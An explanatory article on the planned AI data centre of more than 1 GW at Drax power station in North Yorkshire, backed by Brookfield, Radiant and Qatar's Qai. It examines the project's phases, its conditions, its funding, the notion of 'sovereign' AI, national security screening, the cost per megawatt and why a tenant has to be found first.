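# The Brookfield and Qai data centre planned at Drax power station

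## What was agreed at Drax in November 2026?

Drax power station, near Selby in North Yorkshire, is the largest power station in the United Kingdom. It once burned coal and now burns biomass in the form of compressed wood pellets. On 3 November 2026 its owner, Drax Group, announced an agreement with the investment firm Brookfield and with Radiant, Brookfield's UK-headquartered AI infrastructure company. The three want to build and run an AI data centre of more than 1 gigawatt (GW) on the power station's land. The capital would come from a joint venture between Brookfield and Qai, a subsidiary of Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority. Brookfield estimates that a first phase would cost £2.5bn and that the whole project could cost more than £20bn. When the agreement was announced, the project had no tenant or planning permission, and the partners had not yet committed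 to paying for construction.

### Why a data centre's size comes in megawatts

A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings on one site, full of computers that do work for people elsewhere. In an AI data centre, most of those computers have specialised chips that train AI models or run finished ones, for instance to answer a question put to a chatbot or check a bank payment for fraud.

Floor area would be a poor measure of such a place, since one hall can hold far more computing than another of the same size. A count of chips would go out of date, because operators replace chips every few years and each generation does more work than the last. What stays roughly fixed is the amount of electricity the building can take in and, because nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat, the amount of heat its cooling system can carry away. So developers state size in megawatts (MW), of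 which a thousand make a gigawatt. A 100 MW data centre can draw about 100 MW when it is working flat out. (Some developers count only the computers and leave out the cooling, in which case the real draw is somewhat higher. Drax gives one figure for each phase and does not define it.)

Megawatts measure power, the rate at which something makes or uses electricity. Energy is power multiplied by time. A 3-kilowatt kettle that boils for two minutes uses the same energy as a 10-watt bulb that burns for ten hours, a tenth of a kilowatt-hour, although the kettle draws 300 times as much power while it is on. For a project this large, energy is measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). A 1 GW data centre running continuously for a year (8,760 hours) uses 8.76 TWh, and a 100 MW one uses a tenth of that. People who argue about Drax often confuse the two quantities. The wires and generators have to be big enough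 for the power the data centre draws, while the amount of wood the station would have to burn depends on the energy it supplies.

### The site

The power station has stood near Selby for more than fifty years. Drax says the station supplied enough electricity for five million homes in 2024. Its generating units can produce 2.6 GW, which Drax describes as dispatchable, meaning the operator can turn the output up or down on demand.

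The company also advertises about 4 GW of "grid access". A grid connection is the physical link to the national network together with the contractual right to send or draw a set amount of power through it. In a 2025 press release, Drax listed 2.6 GW of biomass generation and a further 1.3 GW of grid connection, which add up to 3.9 GW. The extra 1.3 GW is network capacity with no biomass unit to supply it, so Drax cannot generate 4 GW of electricity from wood. The 2.6 GW is therefore the starting point for estimating how much power the station itself could give a data centre.

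In a December 2025 trading update, Drax said the site also has more than 1,000 acres, cooling systems, a skilled workforce, a location near the national fibre network, and transformers that once served the coal units. The core of Drax's pitch is that a developer starting from an empty field would have to obtain most of these separately.

### Three phases

Drax divided the project into three phases in its stock market statement of 3 November, *Strategic partnership for GW-scale data centre*.

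| Phase | Capacity | Date | Source of power | Drax's own term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Up to 100 MW | From the first quarter of 2028 | The national grid | Target |
| Phase 2 | A further 500 MW | Between 2028 and 2031 | The station's own generators | Ambition |
| Phase 3 | More, taking the total above 1 GW | After 2031 | The station's own generators, on Drax's expectation of December 2025 | Ambition |

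None of the three rows in the table is a promise. On its web page *Enabling the UK's digital future*, Drax says it is "targeting" Phase 1 and has an "ambition" for the rest, and that the pace of the whole development depends on customer demand.

The Phase 2 figure also appears in two forms that do not obviously agree. On its web page, Drax states an ambition to "ramp up to 500MW of capacity" between 2028 and 2031. Most readers would take this as a running total, with 100 MW at first and 500 MW by 2031. Investegate, a website that republishes company announcements, attaches a machine-written summary to the stock market statement that describes Phase 2 as "an additional 500MW", which would bring the total to 600 MW by 2031.

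A machine-written summary is weak evidence on its own, but Stan (2026), reporting on the same statement for the technology news site The Next Web in *Drax plans a £20B AI data centre at Britain's largest power station*, also wrote that the second phase would add "another 500MW". Drax's subsidy contract also supports this reading. It lets Drax ask to send up to 500 MW to a data centre, and Phase 1 would use none of this allowance because its electricity would come from the grid. Together, 100 MW from the grid and 500 MW from the generators would make 600 MW. The wording on the web page also fits this total if the 500 MW is the size of the second phase alone. So 600 MW by 2031 is the better reading, and a data centre of that size running all year would use about 5.3 TWh. Phase 3 would then have to add more than 400 MW to take the site past 1 GW.

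In Phase 1, the data centre would draw electricity from the national grid through the coal-era transformers, an arrangement that Drax calls "front-of-the-meter". The power station's own generators would supply the data centre only from Phase 2. This supply would be "behind the meter", meaning that the electricity would not pass through the public network. Drax would sell it under a long-term contract known as a power purchase agreement. For this it needs the consent of the government and of the Low Carbon Contracts Company, the government-owned company that is the other party to the subsidy contract.

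Much of the plan predates the partnership. Drax told investors in February 2025 that it was assessing a 1.2 GW data centre. By December 2025 it had settled on a first phase of about 100 MW, which it thought could be running "as soon as 2027", and a later phase of more than 1 GW after 2031. The opening date has since moved to early 2028. The November 2026 agreement added named partners, an intended source of capital and, it seems, a middle phase with a date.

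### Who would do what

Drax, Brookfield and Radiant intend to "jointly develop, deliver and operate" the data centre. Drax provides the land, works out how to connect the data centre to its power supply, and handles the planning work. It had begun preparing the planning application for Phase 1 by December 2025, well before it announced any partner. Radiant designs the data centre and finds the customers. According to Stan, it will look for anchor customers before construction starts. Anchor customers, or anchor tenants, are the main customers, whose commitments to rent capacity allow the developers to raise finance.

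The joint venture of Brookfield and Qai provides the capital. *Qatar's Qai backs UK's Drax data centre project* (2026), in the business publication MEED, presents the deal the same way. Drax's finances largely explain why it wanted outside capital. In December 2025 Drax expected to have up to about £2bn for all its growth investments between 2025 and 2031, including large batteries. Brookfield estimates Phase 1 alone at £2.5bn, which is more than that entire budget.

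Drax presumably expects to contribute more than a lease on the land, because it is one of the parties that must each take a final investment decision on Phase 1, the point at which they commit to spending the money for construction. However, the figures published with the announcement do not include a separate sum for Drax.

### What the parties signed, and what they did not

Drax says it "signed an agreement to develop a strategic partnership". The companies have agreed to work towards a partnership, through which they would then work towards a data centre. Drax mentions no deadline and no penalty for a partner that leaves in its public account of the agreement.

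Drax lists the conditions on Phase 1 in a single sentence. Taken apart, they are these:

- The project needs planning approvals. In Drax's *Trading Update* (2026), published in September, the company was still preparing the application and aimed to submit it "in the coming months".
- It needs regulatory and network approvals from the government and the relevant agencies. Network approvals concern the use of the grid connection, which Drax has to adapt to a new purpose, and it is already working on this with the grid operator.
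- It needs "an acceptable tenant". The adjective gives the partners room to turn down a customer whose terms or credit they dislike.
- The parties have to negotiate the necessary commercial agreements. Drax does not itemise them, but a lease for the tenant and terms among the partners are obvious candidates.
- Each party has to take a final investment decision.

These conditions depend on one another. A tenant will want to know when it can have power and a finished building, which depends on the planning and network approvals. Investors will want a signed tenant before they release billions of pounds. The investment decisions will therefore probably come last. Every party has to make one, so a single refusal could stop Phase 1 or force the others to find a replacement.

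The schedule is also tight, because the first quarter of 2028 is only fourteen to seventeen months after the announcement. In that time the partners have to obtain a planning decision, sign a tenant, conclude the commercial agreements, make the investment decisions and carry out the construction. Some of this work can overlap, and the existing transformers remove one common cause of delay. However, Drax had not submitted its planning application as of mid-September 2026.

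All of these are conditions on Phase 1, the smallest and most advanced part of the scheme. The later phases need further consents, including permission to send the station's own electricity to the data centre. They also need customers for at least five times as much capacity.

Some of the coverage made the investment sound more certain. The web address of Bloomberg's 3 November story, to which Stan links, contains the words "Brookfield Qai to invest 2.5 billion", from which a reader could fairly conclude that the money was on its way. The £2.5bn is Brookfield's estimate of what Phase 1 would cost, and the joint venture is the intended source of the money. Nobody has promised to spend that amount at Drax, and the tenant may not appear or a partner may decide against the project.

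Drax's own publicity went further than Bloomberg's coverage. Biomass Magazine ran the company's press release as *Drax, Brookfield, Radiant and Qai announce £20 billion partnership*. The £20bn is eight times the estimate for Phase 1. It covers the finished project of more than 1 GW, most of which is only an ambition for the years up to 2031 and beyond. It also includes the chips, which are a large part of the cost of any AI data centre and would be bought only as each phase filled up. On its web page, Drax is more cautious and refers to £20bn of "total investment potential". The companies have signed something, but the £20bn is one partner's guess at what the partnership might eventually lead to.

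Drax and Brookfield also "expect to establish" a voluntary community benefits fund, separate from anything the planning authorities may require. They have not said how much money it will hold, and they plan to consult the communities around the station about the fund's design. Drax describes the project as "at an early stage".

### Since the announcement

Drax shares rose on the news. They were up 8.5% on the morning of 3 November, the biggest rise at that point in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized British companies, according to a German market report, *DRAX GROUP plant KI-Rechenzentrum am Pelletkraftwerk* (2026). The rise suggests that investors saw value in the chance of a data centre, but one morning's trading is weak evidence about whether it will be built.

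Will Gardiner, Drax's chief executive, told Bloomberg that the deal "gets us into the data center space", and that Phases 2 and 3 would secure the power station's place in the energy system for another fifty years. Drax would therefore gain most from the phases with the least commitment behind them. Phase 1 would show that the partners can build on the site and attract a customer, but its 100 MW data centre would run on grid electricity and create no new role for the wood-burning units.

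Later in November, Drax's *Notice of Capital Markets Day* invited investors and analysts to a briefing on the 23rd and announced a trading update for that day. The company had said in September that it would give more detail at the briefing on its plans for growth through the decade. Its November web page also directed local residents to a community consultation.

The Stop Burning Trees Coalition, an alliance of groups that oppose burning wood in power stations, quickly started a letter-writing campaign on the petition site Action Network under the title *Stop Drax's Dirty Data Centre*. Its supporters repeated the £20bn figure that Drax's press office had used. They wrote to the leaders of Brookfield, Radiant and Qai, asking them to abandon the partnership. These were sensible targets because Drax needs the joint venture's capital and the investors have yet to take their final decision.

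## Who is putting up the money?

The companies named in the announcement would mostly be investing other people's money. Qai invests for the Qatari state. Brookfield manages savings for pension funds, insurers and governments, and plans to pay its share of the joint venture through a fund whose backers include Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund and the chipmaker Nvidia. Brookfield created Radiant. The partners have not disclosed how they would divide the £2.5bn for Phase 1.

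### Qai

Qatar founded the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), its sovereign wealth fund, in 2005 to manage and invest the state's reserves, which come largely from selling natural gas. The QIA launched Qai in December 2025, the same month Qai and Brookfield announced their joint venture. Qai's mandate is to develop, operate and invest in AI infrastructure and systems in Qatar, the wider Middle East and North Africa, and "international markets". This covers a project in Yorkshire, although most of what Qai has said about itself concerns Qatar.

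Qai's own computing operations are new. In October 2026, a month before the Drax announcement, Qai agreed to place its first chips in a data centre belonging to the Qatari operator MEEZA, according to Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026). Qai supplies the graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, while MEEZA supplies the building and power and looks after the machines. Qai's chief operating officer, Saad Sabah al-Kuwari, said that using MEEZA's space would let Qai "quickly begin serving enterprises". Gulf Times did not report how many chips or megawatts the agreement covers. Renting is a sensible way to start, but it gives Qai little practice in building a 100 MW data centre, so its main contribution at Drax would be capital.

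### Brookfield

Brookfield Asset Management is an alternative asset manager, which means it invests clients' money in assets other than ordinary listed shares and bonds. In its announcement of the joint venture, Brookfield (2025) said it managed more than $1 trillion of assets across infrastructure, renewable power, private equity, property and credit. Its headquarters are in New York, though it is usually called Canadian, and its shares trade in both New York and Toronto. In 2023 it bought Data4, which builds and runs data centres across Europe.

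Brookfield pays for its AI projects mainly through the Brookfield Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Fund (BAIIF), which it launched in November 2025. The fund is seeking $10bn from investors. It launched with $5bn of commitments and with Nvidia and the Kuwait Investment Authority as founding partners, according to Middle East AI News' *Brookfield, Qai form $20B AI infrastructure venture*. Brookfield also talks about a $100bn programme.

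The gap between the two figures is meant to close in two ways. Co-investors put their own money into particular projects alongside the fund, and lenders then advance much of the remaining cost, expecting repayment from the rent. Suppose co-investors matched the fund dollar for dollar. That would make $20bn of equity, the owners' money that takes the first losses, and Brookfield would still have to borrow $80bn to reach $100bn. (Brookfield has not published its intended proportions. The example only shows how much of the programme depends on other people's willingness to invest and lend.)

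Brookfield's later announcements make the $100bn harder to interpret. The fund originally set aside up to $5bn for Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells that generate power at data centres. In July 2026 the two companies raised that partnership to $25bn (Proctor, *Brookfield, Bloom Energy Expand AI Infrastructure Partnership to $25 Billion*, 2026). Later that month Brookfield and the American utility NextEra announced a data centre campus and power plant on a former uranium enrichment site in Kentucky. The project would cost $100bn (Reuters, *NextEra, Brookfield plan US$100 billion data centre at U.S. uranium site*, 2026), as much as the whole programme announced eight months earlier. These totals include partners' money and probably overlap, so adding them would not show how much Brookfield has to spend.

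Phase 1 at Drax, at roughly $3.4bn, is well within the range of projects Brookfield takes on. But Brookfield has plenty of other places to put the money if the Yorkshire site fails to attract a tenant.

### Radiant

Brookfield launched Radiant in November 2025 as part of the AI fund. In February 2026 it merged Radiant with Ori Industries, a London cloud company that rents out AI chips. The combined company was worth $1.3bn, according to three people with knowledge of the matter and a document cited in Reuters' *Brookfield's new AI unit Radiant valued at $1.3 billion after merger* (2026). Ori's investors exchanged their stakes for stakes in Radiant, and Brookfield added new capital. Reuters could not establish how much of the $1.3bn came from Ori, but Ori's accounts suggest it was a small company, with £42.5m of assets after subtracting short-term liabilities at the end of 2024.

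Radiant sells computing power. It plans to serve governments, large companies and telecoms operators under long contracts from what it calls AI factories, meaning large data centres full of AI chips. Tech.eu's *Radiant and Ori merge to deliver sovereign AI cloud at utility scale* (2026) describes a company that would control the land, its power supply, the computers, and the software that divides the computers among customers. Ori supplied the software and a team that had worked on it for more than seven years.

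Radiant aims to lock customers into paying rent for a chip's whole estimated life of five years, according to Private Equity Wire's *Brookfield acquires Ori to launch AI chip leasing venture*, which draws on reporting by Bloomberg. AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so an owner who rents them out by the month could be left with chips nobody wants. A five-year contract shifts most of that risk to the customer, though Radiant still carries the risk that the customer will fail to pay.

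Radiant inherited Ori's on-demand cloud service, which operates from more than 20 data centres around the world. BeBeez's *Brookfield’s Radiant acquires Ori Industries for combined AI cloud platform* (2026) names Kao, EdgeConneX and Centersquare as owners of some of the buildings. Ori's experience is in running chips in space that other companies have built, so the partners will have to rely more on Brookfield to build the Drax data centre. PwC (2026), which advised Ori on the merger, says Ori's customers included governments, regulated businesses and hyperscalers, the handful of companies with the largest clouds. Those relationships could help at Drax, where finding customers is Radiant's job.

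Brookfield would also be on both sides of some negotiations. Its fund owns a large part of Radiant, and it plans to use the same fund to invest in the joint venture that would finance Radiant's data centre. This could speed up agreement, but it also gives Qai a reason to examine any fees or rents paid between the joint venture and Radiant, since Brookfield could gain from terms that cost Qai money.

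### The joint venture

Brookfield and Qai announced a $20bn joint venture on 9 December 2025, mainly to build AI infrastructure in Qatar. The plans included an "Integrated Compute center" to offer the region computing power. The Qatari government promised to support the venture by investing in skills and supply chains. In the Qatar Investment Authority's *Brookfield and Qai Form $20 Billion Strategic Investment Partnership for AI Infrastructure* (2025), QIA chief executive Mohammed Saif Al-Sowaidi said the venture would advance Qatar's National Vision 2030, the state's long-term plan to make the economy less dependent on gas.

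Foreign projects were a smaller part of the plan. Beyond Qatar, the partners would "explore opportunities" to develop and build in "select international markets", which they did not name. Drax is one of these foreign projects. Qai calls it a major initiative of the 2025 venture, according to The Peninsula's *Qai builds strong global AI partnerships through major UK data centre project* (2026). The capital is therefore supposed to come from that venture rather than a new one set up for Yorkshire.

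But the joint venture is too small to fund the whole project. At the exchange rate Stan used in November, Brookfield's £20bn estimate for the full Drax site is $26.8bn. That is a third more than the $20bn announced for the venture, much of which was meant to be spent in Qatar. Phase 1 would take about a sixth of the $20bn. The partners could fund the later phases by enlarging the venture, bringing in other investors or leaving tenants to buy their own chips, whose cost is included in the £20bn. Brookfield and the QIA did not say whether the $20bn is equity only. If it is, the venture could also borrow on top of it.

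They also left out the ownership shares, the mix of equity and debt, and a timetable for paying the money in. The Drax announcement added a cost estimate but none of these terms. It is therefore unknown how much of the £2.5bn would come from each of Qatar, Brookfield's fund and banks.

Qai's contribution could vary widely, as two hypothetical cases show. If lenders provided 70% of the £2.5bn and the two partners split the rest equally, each would contribute £375m. If there were no borrowing at first and Qai held 80% of the venture, Qai would pay £2bn. Both cases would fit the headline that Brookfield and Qai are to invest £2.5bn. Describing the Drax plan as a £2.5bn Qatari investment therefore goes well beyond what the partners have published.

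### Qatari money in Britain

Qatari state investors have been large buyers of British assets for more than fifteen years. They bought the department store Harrods in 2010 for a reported £1.5bn and a 20% stake in the owner of Heathrow airport in 2012 for about £900m. In 2015 the QIA and Brookfield together took over Songbird Estates, the majority owner of the Canary Wharf business district in London, in a deal that valued Songbird at £2.6bn.

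The most useful comparison is Canary Wharf, which the same two investors have owned together for more than a decade. That deal involved a sum close to the estimate for Phase 1, but the risk was different. Canary Wharf already had office towers and tenants paying rent, whereas at Drax the partners would have to build the data centre and find tenants for it.

The two governments have encouraged this investment. In May 2022 they signed a Strategic Investment Partnership, under which Qatar said it would invest up to £10bn in the UK over five years, in fields such as financial technology, life sciences and cyber security. During a state visit by the Emir in December 2024, Qatar promised £1bn for climate technology. If Qai's share of Phase 1 were £375m, as in the first example above, it would be less than 4% of the £10bn. There is no final investment decision yet, so much of the spending at Drax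 would probably fall after the five years end in May 2027.

The project has had a warm reception in Qatar. Al-Sharq's *إشادة بريطانية بالشراكة مع قطر في الذكاء الاصطناعي* ("British praise for the partnership with Qatar in artificial intelligence", 2026) reported on 18 November that several British ministers and officials had welcomed the plan. This suggests some political goodwill, but ministers routinely welcome foreign investment, and praise is not planning permission or consent to sell the station's power. Al-Sharq and The Peninsula share a chairman, so their coverage should not count as two independent signs of enthusiasm.

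The partners describe the deal differently to different audiences. Qai was "Qatar's AI company" in the joint venture's announcement, but in The Peninsula it is a "global technology company" that is expanding its presence in the UK. Drax names Brookfield and "UK-headquartered" Radiant on its web page explaining the project to the British public, but does not mention Qai. Drax says twice on the page that the project could strengthen the UK's "sovereign AI capability", but does not say that a foreign state is to supply some of the money.

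### Can a foreign state help to build "sovereign" AI?

Drax does not define the phrase, but comes closest when it says that building data centre capacity "in the UK is important to strengthening sovereign AI capability". On this reading, capability is sovereign if the computers are in the UK, whoever owns them.

Radiant uses "sovereign" in much the same way, to describe a cloud in which data stays within national borders. So does Qai in Qatar, where it tells local businesses that the MEEZA site will keep their data in the country and under Qatari jurisdiction. By the same test, computing in Yorkshire would be sovereign for Britain, even with Qatari funding.

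A data centre in Yorkshire has to obey British law on data protection, security and planning, and British courts can enforce it. The owners could not move the building, its grid connection or its cooling system abroad in a dispute. Paying for a data centre does not give an investor the right to read what is on the computers. Drax names itself, Brookfield and Radiant as the site's operators, so, going by the published plan, Qai would provide capital but take no part in the daily running.

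The British government has offered up to £2bn of public money under its Compute Roadmap, a plan to expand the country's computing capacity, according to Reuters. The first 100 MW at Drax alone could cost more than that. If ministers insisted on British owners for every large site, Britain would probably get fewer sites, and British users would rent more of their computing from abroad.

Critics can reply that location is only part of the matter, because the owners of a data centre decide whom to rent it to, at what price, and whether to expand or sell. These choices are important because computing power is scarce. A British hospital or university gains little sovereign capability from a data centre in Selby if a foreign company has leased all of it for five years. An owner with national goals might also choose differently from a purely commercial one, and Al-Sowaidi has said that the joint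 venture exists partly to advance Qatar's goals. In a chip shortage, the venture might have to decide whether to supply Doha or Yorkshire first.

Through Brookfield, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia have an interest in the deal as well as Qatar. Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund is a founding partner in the fund through which Brookfield plans to invest. Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, backed Ori through its venture arm, which now owns part of Radiant because Ori's investors kept their stakes in the merger. The arm's holding may well be tiny, and investors in a fund do not normally run the fund's projects.

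A foreign-owned data centre seems to qualify as "sovereign" in the weak sense that Drax uses, but not automatically in a stronger one. If Britain wants to be able to rely on the computing power in a crisis, the contracts matter more than the shareholders' nationality. The government could, for example, reserve some capacity for British public bodies or require its consent before the site changes owners. The partners have announced no such terms. The tenant's nationality could matter too, because American law can oblige an American cloud company to hand over data it controls, even when the data is stored abroad.

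### Could ministers block the investment?

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets the government examine, restrict or stop deals that could harm national security, whatever the investor's nationality. Whether it would apply to Drax depends largely on the ownership terms, which the partners have kept private.

An investor must notify the government and wait for approval before its stake or votes in a company working in certain sensitive fields rise above 25%, and again at 50% and 75%. There were 17 of these fields when the Act took effect in January 2022, including energy, AI and data infrastructure. A deal that goes ahead without the required approval is legally void. If Qai and Brookfield owned the data centre company equally, both would be above the 25% threshold.

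That alone would not trigger the duty, because the regulations define each field narrowly. Owning a data centre does not automatically count as working in data infrastructure or AI, and a company the partners had just formed to build one might not yet be doing anything on the list. Drax's generating business fits the energy category more clearly, but the announced plan is to invest in a new data centre, not to buy Drax's shares.

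Ministers can also "call in" a deal outside the mandatory list if they reasonably suspect a risk to national security, up to five years after it completes. This power covers land and other assets, so it could apply to a long lease on part of the Drax estate. Investors who want certainty can voluntarily notify the government and ask for clearance first.

Under the government's published policy, officials consider the sensitivity of the asset, the character of the investor and the amount of control the investor would gain. The asset is the strongest reason for a review here, because Britain classes data centres as critical infrastructure and this one would have a direct link to the country's largest power station from Phase 2. The investor is less of a worry, because Qatar is a friendly state with a long record of investing in Britain, and the policy rules out judging an investor solely by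 its country of origin. Control is the hardest to assess. Qai would pose a much smaller risk with a minority stake and no access to the site than if it could appoint managers or veto tenants.

Clearance could affect the timetable even if the government approved the deal. Officials have 30 working days to decide whether to call in a notified deal. A full assessment takes up to another 30 working days, and the government can extend it by 45. The whole process could take about five months, and the schedule gives the partners less than a year and a half to open Phase 1. Drax says Phase 1 needs approvals from "Government and the relevant agencies", which could include clearance under the Act, but it does not name the Act.

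Two earlier cases involving the United Arab Emirates show how differently Britain can treat Gulf state money. After an Abu Dhabi-backed bid for the Telegraph newspapers, Parliament passed a law in 2024 to stop foreign states controlling British newspapers. In January 2024, ministers used the 2021 Act to let e&, a telecoms company majority-owned by the Emirati state, keep its 14.6% stake in Vodafone, on condition that Vodafone set up a committee to oversee work affecting national security. A data centre is much more like a telecoms network than a newspaper, so if ministers did review the Drax investment, they would probably follow the Vodafone example and approve it with limits on Qai's access and influence.

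## What would £2.5bn buy, and who would use it?

About two-thirds of the £2.5bn would probably go on AI chips and supporting equipment. The rest would pay for the building, electrical plant and cooling. At 100 MW, the data centre could run roughly 40,000 chips of the kind Nvidia was selling in 2025, enough for a serious computing business but about a tenth of what a 1 GW site could run. The partners still need a customer, and without one they would struggle to borrow.

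### The cost per megawatt

Phase 1 works out at £25m per megawatt (£2.5bn for 100 MW), compared with £20m for the full site (£20bn for 1 GW). The remaining £17.5bn would have to cover at least 900 MW, at about £19m per megawatt. These figures are rough, because Phase 1 is "up to" 100 MW and Brookfield says only that the total could exceed £20bn. A first phase might well cost more per megawatt, because its budget has to cover roads, drains and network links that later buildings can share.

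Brookfield's £20bn includes chips, but the coverage is less explicit about whether the £2.5bn for Phase 1 does. In *Drax unveils £20bn plans for new data centre*, Hunt (2026) includes chips in the £20bn total and describes the £2.5bn as the initial part of it. In *Brookfield plans £20bn AI data centre at Drax power station*, Sean (2026) concludes from this that the £2.5bn covers chips too.

The £2.5bn almost certainly includes chips. If it didn't, Phase 1 would cost more per megawatt without chips than the whole site would cost with them. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a large AI data centre typically costs $44bn per gigawatt, of which $30bn is computing hardware and $14bn is everything else. At $1.34 to the pound, the $14bn is about £10m per megawatt, well under half the Drax figure.

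Brookfield's £2.5bn estimate is close to the cost implied by Epoch's rate if the 100 MW at Drax has to run the cooling as well as the servers. Epoch counts only the power that reaches the servers, which would then be perhaps 80 MW, giving a cost of £2.6bn. If all 100 MW is for servers, the cost would be £3.3bn. Drax does not say what its 100 MW covers.

The same method gives £26bn for a site that draws 1 GW in total, so the £20bn looks low. Brookfield may expect hardware to get cheaper, or may have picked a round number it was confident the project would exceed. Either way, the £20bn is less useful as a budget than the £2.5bn.

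### Where the money would go

Brookfield's *Building the Backbone of AI* (2025) forecasts industry-wide spending of $4 trillion on computing infrastructure and $2 trillion on data centres, from buying the land to having them ready for use. Computing's two-thirds share of the total is close to Epoch's 68%, though the comparison is rough because the $4 trillion includes some chip design and manufacturing.

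The evidence for breaking down the remaining third is weaker. *Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost*, an anonymous compilation of industry estimates, gives cost shares for an ordinary large American data centre, excluding its computers. The table applies Epoch's split to the £2.5bn, then uses those shares to divide the part not spent on computing hardware.

| Part of Phase 1 | Rough cost |
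|---|---|
| Chips, servers and the network between them | £1.7bn |
| Electrical plant | £320m to £360m |
| Cooling | £160m |
| Land and the basic building | £135m to £170m |
| Fitting out and other costs | £160m to £200m |

Analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, attribute a larger share of the cost to machinery. They put mechanical and electrical systems at close to a third of the total, including about 6% for generators and turbines, 5% for transformers and 4% for backup batteries, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. On that basis, the electrical and cooling plant at Drax could cost about £800m, leaving less for chips. Bernstein's percentages and dollar amounts imply a total of roughly $35bn per gigawatt, or £26m per megawatt, again close to the figure for Phase 1.

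The Drax site would mainly save the partners time. Its land and old transformers would probably save them less than a tenth of the budget. On Bernstein's figures, all the transformers for a 100 MW site would cost about £125m, and the data centre would still need many smaller ones to bring the voltage down for the servers. Land is only part of one of the smaller items in the table.

The chips would also lose their economic value long before the building did. If they last five years, as Radiant assumes, the owners would need about £340m a year from customers just to recover the chips' purchase price. A building that stood for twenty years would need four sets of chips.

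### How many chips could 100 MW run?

What £2.5bn would buy depends on the chip. A sensible starting point is Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack that holds 72 AI chips, ordinary processors and the switches that connect them. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* uses the same rack to work out how many servers a given amount of power can support. The rack's power draw below is a typical published figure, and the two allowances after it are assumptions.

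1. The rack draws about 130 kilowatts (kW). Divided among 72 chips, that is 1.8 kW each, including each chip's share of the server.
2. Storage and network equipment outside the racks might take a tenth of the computing power, which brings the figure to 2 kW per chip.
3. Cooling and electrical losses might add another quarter, making 2.5 kW.
4. Dividing 100 MW, or 100,000 kW, by 2.5 kW gives 40,000 chips.

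Plans for another British data centre suggest a similar number. In September 2025 the cloud company Nscale said it would put 23,040 of Nvidia's slightly newer GB300 chips in a 50 MW data centre at Loughton in Essex. At that density, 100 MW at Drax would support about 46,000 chips, or about 37,000 if Nscale's 50 MW excludes cooling.

The partners are unlikely to buy exactly these chips for a 2028 opening, and newer chips have tended to draw more power. If a rack of 72 newer chips drew 200 kW, the same building could hold only about 26,000 chips, but it would probably do more computing in total.

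The hardware spending is also roughly consistent with the chip count. Spending £1.7bn on 40,000 chips comes to £42,500 per chip, including its share of the server and network. That is about $4.1m for a rack of 72, which is within the range of published estimates. This is a weak check because Epoch's cost figures are based on much the same equipment.

### What the computers would be good for

A cluster of 40,000 chips could train a large AI model. Each GB200 chip can in theory do about 2.5 million billion calculations a second at the precision commonly used for training, though training runs achieve perhaps a third of that speed. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024. At that rate, the Drax cluster could do as many in about two weeks.

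But the leading developers now build much larger sites. Epoch expected five data centres of 1 GW or more to come online in 2026, each run by a different company, Quartz (2026) reported in May. Elon Musk's xAI aimed to bring one of them, Colossus 2 in Memphis, to that size within twelve months. These were forecasts, and a site can open well before it reaches full power, but a company with 1 GW in one place could run about 400,000 of the same chips. Epoch also forecast that the first phase of Hyperion, Meta's huge site in Louisiana, would open in January 2028, the same quarter as Phase 1 at Drax.

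A developer competing to train the largest models would therefore have little reason to choose Phase 1 for its main cluster. Phase 1 would be better suited to running finished models for British customers, adapting existing models to a company's own data, and training medium-sized models. Several customers could also share the chips for this work. A bank could take 2,000 and a government department 500, whereas a very large training run needs tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks.

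The price of electricity also gives companies a reason to train their models outside Britain. British businesses pay high prices for power by international standards, and a model can be trained almost anywhere. At an assumed £100 per megawatt-hour, running 100 MW all year would cost about £88m. A customer that wants its data kept in Britain, or quick answers for British users, has a better reason to pay.

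Radiant already plans to sell to customers of this kind, but many of them need far less than 100 MW, which makes it harder to find an anchor tenant. Radiant would have to find one very large customer or sign several smaller ones whose contracts together satisfied the lenders.

### Why the tenant comes before the building

For a project like this, investors usually set up a company that owns only the data centre. Banks lend to that company, and if it cannot repay them, they can seize the data centre but normally have no claim on the investors' other assets. A data centre with ageing chips and no tenant is poor security for a loan, so the banks look mainly at the rent.

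With a signed lease, lenders know how much rent to expect and for how long. The tenant's payments usually go into an account from which the lenders are paid before the owners. If the tenant is a large company with a strong credit rating, the lenders are in effect relying on that company's promise to pay. If the tenant is a start-up paying the same rent, they could lend the project less or charge more interest, because the start-up might not survive for the length of the lease.

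Suppose banks lent 70% of the cost of Phase 1 at 7% interest, with five years to repay the money for the chips and fifteen years for the rest. The data centre company would owe about £290m a year on the chips and £60m on everything else, a total of almost £1m a day, even if it had no tenant. Banks usually want a margin for error, so they might ask for income after running costs of 1.3 times the repayments, or about £460m a year. These loan terms are invented, but any realistic terms would require hundreds of millions of pounds a year from customers.

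The chip loan would end when the five-year lease does, but the building loan would have ten years left. The banks would have to believe that the tenant would renew in 2033 or that another would take its place. That is easier to believe about a building with a large power supply than about five-year-old chips.

The partners also have practical reasons to sign customers early. Different chips need different amounts of power and cooling in each rack, and changing the design during construction is expensive. Some tenants, particularly the largest cloud companies, prefer to install their own chips. The partners might then pay only about £800m for the building and its plant, while the tenant paid the other £1.7bn. In that case, the headline £2.5bn could be a fair estimate of total spending at the site but far more than Brookfield and Qai would spend themselves.

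Radiant could rent the space itself and resell it through its cloud service. The data centre company would then have a tenant on paper but, as Sean points out, somebody still has to sign up to use the computers. Brookfield, which owns much of Radiant, would still bear the risk of not finding those customers.

### What happens if no tenant comes?

On 18 November Drax's web page still listed finding a tenant among the conditions for Phase 1. *Drax Turns a 4 GW Grid Connection* (2026), a post on the Nexithon Technologies blog, argues that a named anchor tenant would be the first credible sign of progress and matters more than the £20bn headline figure. That seems right, because a lease would oblige a customer to pay for years, while a planning application costs little compared with the project.

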